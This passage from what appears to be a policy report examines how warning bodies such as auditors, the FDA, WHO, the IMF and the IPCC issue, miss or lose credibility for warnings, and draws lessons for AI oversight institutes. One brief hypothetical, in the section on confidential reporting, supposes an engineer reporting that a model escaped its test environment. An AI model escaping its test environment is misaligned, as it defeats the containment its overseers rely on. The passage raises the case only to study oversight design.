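Britain's record on misses is poorer. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, found that auditors had warned about only a quarter of the 250 largest listed companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Even among the 66 whose debts exceeded their assets, only 26 had a warning. Auditors had less to go on in some of the other cases, since 60% of the 250 had not reported a loss in their last accounts. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, objected that the research neglected the role of company directors and the government's decision to drop planned reforms, though this objection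 concerns who was to blame more than how many warnings were missing.

Regulators can push auditors to warn more. When Sweden's supervisor began to punish more going-concern failings in 2009, auditors warned more companies that later failed, but also more that survived. In the Netherlands, the financial regulator's *Audit procedures regarding going concern deserve continued attention from the sector* (2025) reports a rising number of warnings about clients that later went bankrupt, and the regulator wants the rise to continue. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how many more healthy companies auditors also warn.

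Every extra warning might also do some harm, because a lender who reads it may cut off credit and cause the failure it warned of. With the wheat forecast, by contrast, farmers' belief in the prediction made it false. The harm from warnings is hard to measure because auditors see confidential documents. If warned companies fail more often, the reason may be the warning itself or something the auditor knew that researchers did not.

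Papakostas and colleagues therefore estimated the effect under several assumptions about this private knowledge. If auditors know little beyond what is public, a warning raises the chance of bankruptcy by about 10 percentage points on average. If they know a great deal, and most of it is bad news, it raises the chance by only 0.3 points. The team concludes that warnings help cause some bankruptcies. But its model assumes that a warning can never save a company, for instance by frightening the directors into raising money. This assumption largely determined the direction of the effect, so the data could only be used to estimate its size.

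Bosman doubts that warnings do much to cause bankruptcy. Only 8% of the Dutch organisations warned went bankrupt within three years of the accounts, so warnings could have caused at most that share to fail. An auditor who stays silent to protect a client is therefore usually protecting it from a fairly small risk, while lenders, suppliers and staff lose their chance to prepare. Bosman estimates that the bankruptcies in the sample affected 127,670 jobs and left debts of €15.7 billion. Most of the debt came from a few large failures, which a simple count of missed bankruptcies doesn't show.

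### A sound warning with a disputed result

In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. It had pooled 24 trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents. Around 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA can order a drug off the market, but it let doctors and families decide whether to use antidepressants and asked them to watch young patients closely. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

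In their 2024 systematic review, Soumerai and colleagues examined what happened after the FDA's warnings about antidepressant use in young people. They found 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs, which compared outcomes after the warnings with earlier trends. Doctors did not appear to monitor young patients more closely. Fewer young people saw a doctor about depression, received a diagnosis or took antidepressants, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide rose. The reviewers concluded that the warnings had probably done more harm than good and called on the FDA to reconsider them.

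The first half of that chain is well supported. Lu and colleagues (2014), for example, used records from 11 health plans and found that antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its expected level in the second year after the warnings. The link to suicide is weaker. Lu and colleagues found a 22% rise in poisonings among adolescents but no change in completed suicides. Spielmans and colleagues (2020), who defend the boxed warning, argue that such poisonings are a poor proxy for suicide attempts. The warning also reached the whole country at once, so researchers have no unwarned group of young Americans for comparison. They have to assume that the old trends would have continued without the warning, even though much else changed in young people's lives during those years.

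The trial results could be correct whichever side of this dispute is right. The FDA asked for closer attention, and many people seem to have responded by avoiding treatment. In the cost-loss rule, *C* has to include whatever people give up when they react to a warning, even if the body never recommended that reaction.

### Counting regulators' mistakes

Hansen and colleagues (2007) looked for examples of the false alarms that critics of precaution often accuse regulators of raising. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged cases of regulation against a risk that was minor or did not exist. They judged only four to be genuine: the US swine flu campaign of 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, fears that irradiated food would harm consumers, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the other cases the risk was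 real or scientists had not settled the question, and in some no regulation had followed.

The European Environment Agency's "Late lessons from early warnings", published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects cases where the response to warnings about real hazards came too late. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. The 2001 volume covers 14 such cases, including benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease.

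Neither work lets us estimate how often warnings are right. "Late lessons" mostly starts from a known harm and looks back for the first person who noticed it. That method nearly always finds a sound warning that people ignored, and it misses warnings from the same years about things that proved harmless. A reader who took its cases as typical would conclude that early warnings are almost always correct.

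Hansen and colleagues, by contrast, started with cases that critics had put forward as false alarms. The critics had every reason to choose their best examples, so it counts against them that only four of the 88 held up. But that figure is not a false alarm ratio, which would require counting all warnings or regulations, including false alarms that everyone has forgotten. The study also excluded alarms that led to no regulation, which a warning-only body would most want to know about. Some of its unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and a co-author also wrote the chapter on false alarms in the second volume of "Late lessons", so the two works are not independent.

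Two differences explain how Hansen's team could find so few false alarms when more than four in five American going-concern warnings were not followed by bankruptcy. The auditors' figure covers every warning in a sample, however tentative, whereas the team's 88 cases came from public arguments about regulation. Regulators also tend to need stronger evidence to restrict a product than auditors need to express doubt. The environmental record does show how long a miss can last when harm builds up slowly and no single event exposes it.

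### Silence and false reassurance

For months before April 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. A local technician was predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas, and officials wanted to calm the public. On March 31 members of the Major Risks Commission, whose experts advise the civil protection department, met in the city. They considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. Before the meeting Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had told a television reporter that the continuing release of energy was a favourable sign, and agreed that residents could relax over a glass of wine. Small earthquakes do not make a large one less likely.

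On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives later said their families had always gone outside after a strong tremor but had stayed indoors that night because of what officials had told them.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that the seven assessed the earthquake risk superficially and wrongly reassured people, but many news reports said they had gone to jail for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

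If the commission had said nothing, people would have kept their old habits, and the probability of harm would have stayed at *p*, its level without a warning. Reassurance can push the probability above *p* by persuading people to drop precautions they already take. Both errors occurred in Armero, where people got no clear official order to leave and some were told to stay calm. A body can be right not to recommend an evacuation and still do harm by telling people they are safe.

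### What carries over to AI

Few AI warnings have been scored for accuracy. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and warned that people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had never said how much misuse would have proved the warning right, and the delay may have prevented some, but people still cite the episode as a false alarm.

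Auditors' mistakes can be counted because an auditor has to reach a judgement on every company. An AI institute could do the same by recording, for each model it tested, whether it had warned and how likely it thought the harm was by a stated date. It could keep the record private at first. Years later, outsiders could count its silences as well as its warnings, rather than rely on the cases people happened to remember.

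Even so, the record would grow slowly. An institute that tested 30 models a year and warned as often as the American auditors did would issue about two warnings a year. After a decade it would have around 22, too few to tell a false alarm ratio of 80% from one of 65%. Scoring each warning would also be harder than checking a list of bankruptcies, since an AI company may change its model in response.

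The L'Aquila case is relevant to how an institute reports a clean test. The public can hear "We found no dangerous capability" as "this model is safe", and a hospital or a bank might drop checks as a result. The institute can reduce that risk by saying what it did not test and which precautions users should keep. The antidepressant warnings suggest that it should take the same care when reporting bad news, because people who hear only that a chatbot can harm troubled users may take away the one source of help that some of those users have.

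Missed filings of Dutch company accounts can be a simpler warning sign, because a company in trouble often stops filing before anyone warns about it. Similarly, if an AI developer that had regularly shared its models with an institute suddenly stopped, the institute would have no test result to report, but it could publish the date it last received a model.

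## Who decides to warn and what they can see

Even with the same evidence and the same threshold for warning, one body might issue a warning when another does not. The difference often comes from arrangements that look administrative: who appoints the members, who pays for the work, who calls meetings, how many votes a warning needs, and whether members can examine the danger for themselves.

### How many people must agree

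Suppose nine experts vote independently on whether to warn. Each has a 70% chance of voting for a warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. These figures are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on the rule for combining the votes.

| Who can issue the warning | Real dangers that lead to a warning | Harmless cases that lead to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One official with the same judgement | 70% | 20% |
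| A majority (five of nine) | 90% | 2% |
| All nine together | 4% | Almost none |
| Any three members | 99.6% | 26% |

A majority vote misses fewer dangers and raises fewer false alarms than a single official, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Requiring unanimity almost guarantees that the body will miss dangers. Letting any three members publish a warning catches nearly every danger but raises the most false alarms.

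The majority's advantage shrinks if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, as people who have read the same papers often do. It also depends on attendance if the number of votes required is based on the full membership, as it is for the EU panel's qualified alerts. If three of the nine members are away and a warning still needs five votes, the share of real dangers that lead to a warning falls from 90% to 42%.

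Under a consensus rule, committees usually revise a warning until the most reluctant member can accept it, so they are more likely to issue a late or vague warning than none at all. A single official can act within hours, but a minister or company that wants to stop a warning then has only one person to persuade. Giving a minority of members the right to publish their own view protects against that pressure, though a recipient who hears several opinions from one body can pick the most convenient.

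*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, tries to combine these rules in a design for the UN's AI panel. The panel's 15 to 20 experts would agree by consensus on an annual report that includes every credible position. A council of 40 states could change the wording only by a two-thirds majority, so softening a finding would take 27 states, though any state could add a dissenting footnote. The finished report would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 states could block it. Working groups could issue urgent warnings more easily, by releasing drafts of special reports without asking the council. The UN chose a simpler structure, with no council of states above its experts.

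### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

At the World Health Organization (WHO), one official, the Director-General, decides whether to warn, with advice from a committee. The International Health Regulations, amended by the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), set the criteria. The Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General then issues non-binding recommendations to states on matters such as screening and travel.

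Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General must consult the country where the outbreak is happening. If they agree that there is one, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General makes the final decision either way.

The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a roster, calls its meetings and sends it the agenda. The affected country can present its case and should have an expert on the committee, but it can't postpone a meeting. Governments have more influence over the Director-General, whom they elect every five years, and over WHO's budget. An outside review published by WHO (2011) described the organisation as both a "moral voice" for health and a "servant of its Member States".

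### Swine flu and the secret committee

Margaret Chan, then WHO Director-General, made the first such declaration on April 25, 2009, over H1N1 swine flu. On June 11 she declared a pandemic under a separate WHO scale, which measured how far a flu virus had spread, not how many people it killed. She called the pandemic moderate, but some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, and they ended up with large stocks they did not need.

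In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of legislators from across the continent, accused WHO of vastly overestimating the danger and health authorities of wasting large sums, in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*. It also objected that WHO would not publish the names and interests of the Emergency Committee's members. The same month, an investigation in the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, replied that profits had never influenced WHO's decisions, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds* (2010).

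The outside reviewers, who had full access to WHO's internal documents, found no evidence of malfeasance. But they criticised WHO for keeping the Emergency Committee's membership secret, which had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide. The committee's chair, John Mackenzie, was at first one of the reviewers and had to resign from the review.

The charge that WHO overreacted is harder to settle. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, far more than the roughly 18,500 deaths that laboratories had confirmed. The virus did spread around the world, so the declaration was not a false alarm by WHO's own criteria. PACE had a better case when it complained, as Meyer later did, that WHO was slow to revise its assessment. The regulations now require the Director-General to tell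 states who sat on the committee.

Publishing experts' conflicts of interest doesn't remove them, and the people who know an industry best have often worked for it. PACE suggested a public fund for independent expertise, possibly financed by a compulsory contribution from drug companies. Morse and colleagues would keep anyone with current industry or government ties off the main expert committee, but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The problem is worse in AI, because a handful of companies employ many of the people who have worked on the most advanced models.

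### Two late declarations

Guinea confirmed an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. On June 21 Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating many of the patients, said the epidemic was out of control. Chan did not convene the Emergency Committee until August 6. The committee was unanimous, and Chan declared an emergency on August 8, by which time more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

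The committee could not vote until Chan convened it, so no voting rule caused this delay. In 2015 the Associated Press reported, based on internal emails, that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June but feared it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, found the delay unjustifiable.

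Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who was Director-General by the time of COVID-19, convened the committee much sooner. It split roughly in half when it met on January 22, 2020, and was still divided when it met again the next day. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the rules offered no intermediate level of alert. Tedros held off on January 23, when WHO had counted 581 confirmed cases. A week later the count was 7,818, the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one.

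In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that Tedros could have declared an emergency on January 22. But it called February a lost month, because most governments did little after the declaration. Many acted only in March, when Tedros began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the regulations. The committee's division delayed the declaration by a week, which probably did less harm than governments' inaction over the following month.

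Tedros had waited for agreement before, but in July 2022 he declared mpox an emergency even though nine committee members opposed a declaration and six supported one.

### A higher level, and a declaration without a committee

The amended regulations took effect in September 2025 and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that meets all four of these conditions:

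- It has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding those countries' capacity to treat people, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

Because a high risk of meeting the first three criteria is enough, the Director-General doesn't have to wait for the damage to occur, whereas famine classifiers do. The new level may help with governments like those that ignored the ordinary one in February 2020. It doesn't help when experts find even the ordinary level premature, as several did that January. A lower level might have helped in that situation, but states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert". Governments may also take an ordinary emergency less seriously now that a higher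 level exists.

The first declaration under the new rules came in May 2026. On May 5, WHO picked up reports of an unusual cluster of deaths in Ituri, in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, 2026). By May 15, laboratories had identified Bundibugyo virus, which causes Ebola disease and has no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros consulted the Congolese and Ugandan governments and declared an emergency on May 17, though not a pandemic emergency. He told reporters that no Director-General had ever declared an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026).

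The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him. Health Policy Watch reported that its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the situation was an emergency. Consulting experts after the decision saves time but makes it much harder for them to disagree, because a reversal within two days would embarrass WHO and confuse everyone else.

A strict reader could also object that the regulations list the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis by Reza Khabook, nevertheless praises the declaration's procedural basis. The paragraph that Tedros relied on had hardly changed since 2005, so Chan could have tried the same in June 2014. The rules allowed both the slow response and the fast one, but the official's willingness to act differed, as did,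 probably, the affected governments' willingness to cooperate.

Tedros decided quickly, but the warning still came late. By the time of his declaration, Ituri already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and he said the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it. Khabook links such gaps in detection to cuts in American aid, which left thousands of community health workers, often the first to notice an outbreak, without jobs. The United States had also been WHO's largest funder, and WHO has cut programmes in both countries since losing that money.

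### Whether states followed the advice

WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, arguing that restrictions push people toward unmonitored informal crossings. The next day, the United States announced restrictions on travellers from three African countries, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). Jordan and Bahrain followed on May 19 and Canada on May 27. Uganda, which WHO Director-General Tedros had consulted before the declaration, closed its border with the Democratic Republic of the Congo the same day as Canada, AJMC (2026) reported.

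The EU kept to the advice despite American pressure to change course, but bans elsewhere affected European airlines. According to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe in Uganda because other countries restricted crew members who had passed through.

Reuters listed countries that had announced measures, so its list can't show what share of all countries complied. Rhymer and Speare (2017) provide a better count for the earlier West African outbreak, when 58 countries, roughly three in ten, went beyond WHO's travel advice or disregarded it. Most countries complied, but affected countries still suffered from the bans. The regulations let a state go further than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and informs WHO within 48 hours, but they set no penalty for a state that lacks such grounds.

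These bans also affect what WHO learns. Tedros warned in May that they could discourage countries from reporting outbreaks openly, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). A government that expects to lose flights and trade has a reason to delay reporting. A warning body's sources watch what happens to earlier sources, and AI companies would do the same if an institute's warning drove away one company's customers.

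### Why the IMF did not warn

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews its members' economies and warns them of risks. In 2011, its Independent Evaluation Office, which answers to the IMF's board and not to its management, published a review of the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007. The office found that the IMF had given few clear warnings before the financial crisis and had surrounded those with optimism. In Iceland, banks' assets had grown to nearly ten times the size of the economy, yet IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" in 2007.

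The evaluators blamed groupthink, weak methods and the assumption that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely. Staff in separate departments did not combine their findings. Many also told the evaluators that they censored themselves because challenging the views of powerful member countries, or of their own superiors, could harm their careers. None of these problems involved a vote. In 2005 the Fund's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had warned publicly that financial innovation might be making the world riskier, but the warning had little effect on the Fund's work.

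Poor access explains only part of the failure. The United States had not undergone the Fund's detailed review of its financial system, which was then voluntary, and staff lacked some data on individual banks. But the evaluators found that staff had also ignored or misread information they already had. They recommended that the Fund actively seek out dissenting views and reward staff who raised them. Even allowing for hindsight, the case suggests that the right to publish a minority view should start with the people who write the first draft, because their warnings may be removed before the report reaches the members who vote.

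### Does consensus understate climate risk?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needs consensus twice, first among its scientists and then among the governments that approve the summary. Critics have long argued that this produces cautious reports, and sea level is their best example. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because its scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. They disclosed this in the report, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit. Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) found that the sea had been rising about 60% faster than the panel's central projection.

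Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) see a wider pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmist, and so demand stronger evidence for a frightening claim than for a reassuring one.

The temperature record doesn't fit that pattern well. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that warming had closely matched the panel's projections. The first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, but the rate over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate did not grow as assumed. The panel has also overstated dangers. Its 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the review process failed to correct the error.

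Governments' approval of the summaries is a separate problem. In 2014, when approving the summary on cutting emissions, they removed charts that grouped countries by income. The dispute was more about responsibility than danger, and the charts stayed in the full report.

The evidence suggests that consensus understates risk mainly when experts can't agree on how to estimate the worst outcomes and so leave them out. That should worry an AI body, because its experts disagree most about catastrophic outcomes. In 2021 the climate panel found a partial remedy, which was to report a possible outcome without agreeing on its probability. It gave a likely range for sea level rise, then added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and stated that it had low confidence in that figure.

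### What the body can see

An AI oversight body can miss a danger that a company keeps from it, even if its voting rules are good. It needs access to models and to logs of what they did, and it often needs permission to publish what it finds. It can get information in four main ways.

| Source of information | What the body is likely to learn | What limits its warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | What a company chooses to show, often before release | The terms of the agreement, and the wish for future access |
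| Legal demands | Records that exist and that the body knows to ask for | Rules on trade secrets and confidentiality |
| Protected whistleblowing | What managers have kept quiet | The need to confirm the claim without exposing the informant |
| Confidential no-blame reports | Mistakes and near misses that nobody else saw | The promise not to identify the people involved |

Voluntary access can be generous. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, the testing organisation METR could read the model's written reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the report. Readers can't tell whether the staff removed anything important, but the disclosure lets them take that possibility into account. Morse and colleagues suggest that companies might share more if a UN panel met an industry council at least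 three times a year. Those meetings would suit news about trends better than news about one company's failures, because its competitors would hear it.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call for tiered disclosure, in which, for example, the public might see a conclusion while vetted experts see the evidence. WHO's regulations go further by setting out in advance when confidentiality ends. WHO can follow up press reports and other unofficial information, but it must ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country must reply within 24 hours. It generally can't share what a government tells it with other states until one of several conditions is met, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, or evidence that the country can't contain the disease. If a country refuses WHO's help and the danger is serious enough, WHO should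 tell other states what it knows.

An AI institute could write similar conditions into its testing agreements. These might let it warn others if a company released a model without fixing a serious fault, or if the same fault appeared in other companies' models. The company would know the terms before it shared anything, so a warning would not breach its trust.

The power to demand evidence can help an oversight body that cannot compel changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but it can subpoena evidence when it investigates accidents. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing still had not named the employees on the team that handled such panels. Boeing supplied the names within hours, but it said it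 had no record of the work on that panel, and security video from the factory had been overwritten. An AI oversight body that may need a model's logs therefore needs both the power to demand them and a law requiring companies to store them. The EU panel can demand information only indirectly, by asking the AI Office to request it.

A whistleblower can reveal a problem that an oversight body would not have thought to ask about. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and an independent organisation.

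California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify. It also doesn't list independent expert panels among the protected recipients. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It does less for someone who thinks a model is dangerous but can't point to a rule the company has broken. A warning-only body would benefit from being a protected recipient, because its informants would not have to make a legal case first.

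American aviation gets far more reports by making it safe to admit small mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days, provided they have committed no other violation in the previous five years. This applies even if the FAA learns of the violation from somebody else. NASA's analysts can call the pilot for details before they remove the name and return the identifying part of the form.

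Once NASA removes the name from a report, nobody can ask the reporter a follow-up question. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or only that pilots are reporting its problems more often. NASA can say that a chart is confusing, but it can't tell from the reports how often pilots misread it.

The scheme would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few leading developers. If an engineer reported that a model had escaped its test environment, removing the engineer's name would hardly hide the company, and the company could probably work out who had written the report. The receiving body could hold such reports until it had several similar ones, though this would cause delays. Or it could use a report only as a reason to ask every developer the same question, so that none could tell which company the report was about.

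## How warnings gain and lose credibility

A body that can see a danger clearly and is free to describe it still has to persuade people, because ignoring its warning doesn't carry the penalties that ignoring a regulator's order does. The body can also usually issue a false warning as easily as a true one. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by it and the listener can't immediately check it.

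### Why cheap talk can still inform

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the listener knows that the speaker wants something different. Suppose an institute measures a danger on a scale from 0 to 100, where every level is equally likely. A minister wants precautions that match the danger, so a danger of 50 calls for precautions of strength 50. The institute always wants precautions 10 points stronger than the minister does.

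If the minister believed the institute's exact figures, the institute would report 60 whenever it found 50. The minister would learn to subtract 10, the institute would add another 10, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But the institute can still credibly send one of two messages, "low" for any danger below 30 and "high" for any danger above it. The minister then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. The institute has no reason to exaggerate a low danger, because doing so would get it far more precaution than it wants. If the danger is 20, the institute wants precautions of 30, so it honestly reports "low" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. If the danger is 40, it wants precautions of 50 and honestly reports "high".

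The further apart the two sides' interests are, the fewer different messages can be informative. If *b* is the gap between those interests as a fraction of the scale, *n* different messages can be informative only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1.

| Gap between the institute and the minister | Most messages that can carry meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 4 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the minister learns nothing |

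In the example, "low" covers 30 points of the scale and "high" covers 70. A body that leans toward alarm is therefore more precise when it reassures than when it warns. An institute that needs an AI company's goodwill leans toward reassurance, so its rare alarms should be given the most weight.

In a 2001 extension of the model, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that hearing two experts is no better than hearing one if both are biased in the same direction, but always better if they are biased in opposite directions.

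The model describes a single conversation in which the minister knows exactly what the institute wants, but real listeners often have to guess at a body's motives. The model also always allows an outcome in which the minister ignores every message, so the institute has no reason to make its messages meaningful. A body that loses its audience may struggle to regain it even if its warnings improve.

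Statements are more credible when the speaker can lose something by misusing them. Mengesha applies this idea to AI companies' safety promises. Companies would file time-stamped plans in a registry, stating what they would do if a particular danger arose, and might post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act. Most warning bodies post no bond, but they can damage their reputation by misusing warnings.

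### How reputation makes experts too quiet or too loud

Concern for reputation usually encourages honesty, but it can also distort advice. In a model that Stephen Morris published in 2001, a listener suspects that an adviser may be biased. For example, a minister might wonder whether an institute is hostile to the AI industry. A hostile institute would warn regardless of what it found, so an unbiased one that warns about a real danger looks a little more hostile and is trusted less next time. The unbiased institute may therefore withhold a warning so that later ones are believed. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information.

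Experts may also keep quiet to avoid disagreeing with their peers. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that managers imitate one another because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than making the same mistake as everyone else. That would help explain why IMF staff censored themselves before the 2008 crisis.

In a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, people who want to seem like quick learners exaggerate, early in their careers, how much new evidence has changed their minds. Later they react too little, because changing course would reveal that they had been wrong. A young AI institute might similarly overstate its first alarming result and then be slow to withdraw it years later. Nobody has measured how strongly either pressure acts on AI bodies, but both suggest that these bodies will need a record of their judgements so that others don't have to rely on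 the impression they make.

### Do false alarms breed disbelief?

Mengesha writes that false positives "erode credibility" and create pressure to relax standards, and many officials agree. American tornado warnings are one of the best tests of this claim, because forecasters issue many of them and most are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings had been false alarms. They controlled for factors such as each tornado's strength and how far in advance forecasters had warned of it. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Warning more readily would not by itself save lives, because the extra false alarms would roughly cancel out the benefit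 of catching more tornadoes.

Three other teams asked people directly. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to ask people how accurate they thought the warnings were, how much they trusted the National Weather Service and how they would respond to a hypothetical warning, then matched the answers with official records. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states, including about 1,000 mobile home residents, and compared the answers with local records.

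| | Actual false alarms | Perceived false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More false alarms went with more deaths and injuries | Not studied |
| Trainor and colleagues | More false alarms went with less protective action | No link to the actual ratio |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Past errors partly explained how accurate people thought the warnings were | People who saw more errors trusted the service less and were less inclined to take shelter |
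| Lim and colleagues | No link to protective action | No link to the actual ratio, but people who perceived more false alarms were *more* likely to act |

Perceived and actual false alarm ratios often bear little relation to each other, partly because people differ in what they count as a false alarm. A resident who sees the wreckage in the next town may remember a narrow escape, even if the official count treats the warning as false. Some respondents in Trainor and colleagues' survey thought a false alarm meant somebody had set off the siren by accident.

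Lim and colleagues compared counties where nearly every tornado warning was a false alarm, so their results can't show what would happen if half the warnings were correct. The average county in their sample had a false alarm ratio of about 88%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where no warning in five years had been followed by a confirmed tornado.

The surprising finding that people who perceive more false alarms take more shelter may reflect attentiveness. Someone who follows every warning will notice more false alarms and also be more willing to act. That pattern could appear even if each false alarm made a given person slightly less willing to act next time. People who considered the warnings accurate were also more likely to act, which fits this explanation. The casualty study avoids this problem by using deaths instead of questionnaire answers, but places with many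 false alarms may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

False alarms probably make people somewhat less attentive to warnings, but none of these studies found the collapse of trust described in Aesop's fable. They also don't provide the compliance rates that the earlier comparison of high and low warning thresholds depended on. The effect could well be larger for AI. A family that heeds a tornado warning spends half an hour in a hallway, while a company that heeds an AI warning might delay a product for months. A company that has received three warnings in a year will also know exactly how many were wrong.

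Stating a probability can limit the damage from false alarms. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided each simulated winter night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They received a temperature forecast and advice about salting, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate did not make people significantly more likely to follow the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and the quality of decisions.

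In three experiments published in 2012, people who saw only a predicted temperature grew reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate. People who also saw a probability were less affected. Participants did best when they saw both a probability and advice on what to do. However, they got quick feedback on many small decisions, and a minister deciding about an AI model gets almost none.

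### Nine years of yellow and orange

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale for the risk of terrorism. It ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow, and officials raised it to orange five times by the end of 2003. They used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. After that alert, the level for air travel stayed at orange until the system ended in 2011.

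A warning conveys nothing if it is issued regardless of what the issuer knows. A traveller who heard at an airport in 2009 that the US terrorism threat level was orange learned only that it hadn't changed. The colour-coded alerts rarely included a place, a date or a useful precaution. When officials did offer advice, in February 2003, they suggested that households stock up on plastic sheeting and duct tape. Hardware shops sold out, and comedians mocked the advice.

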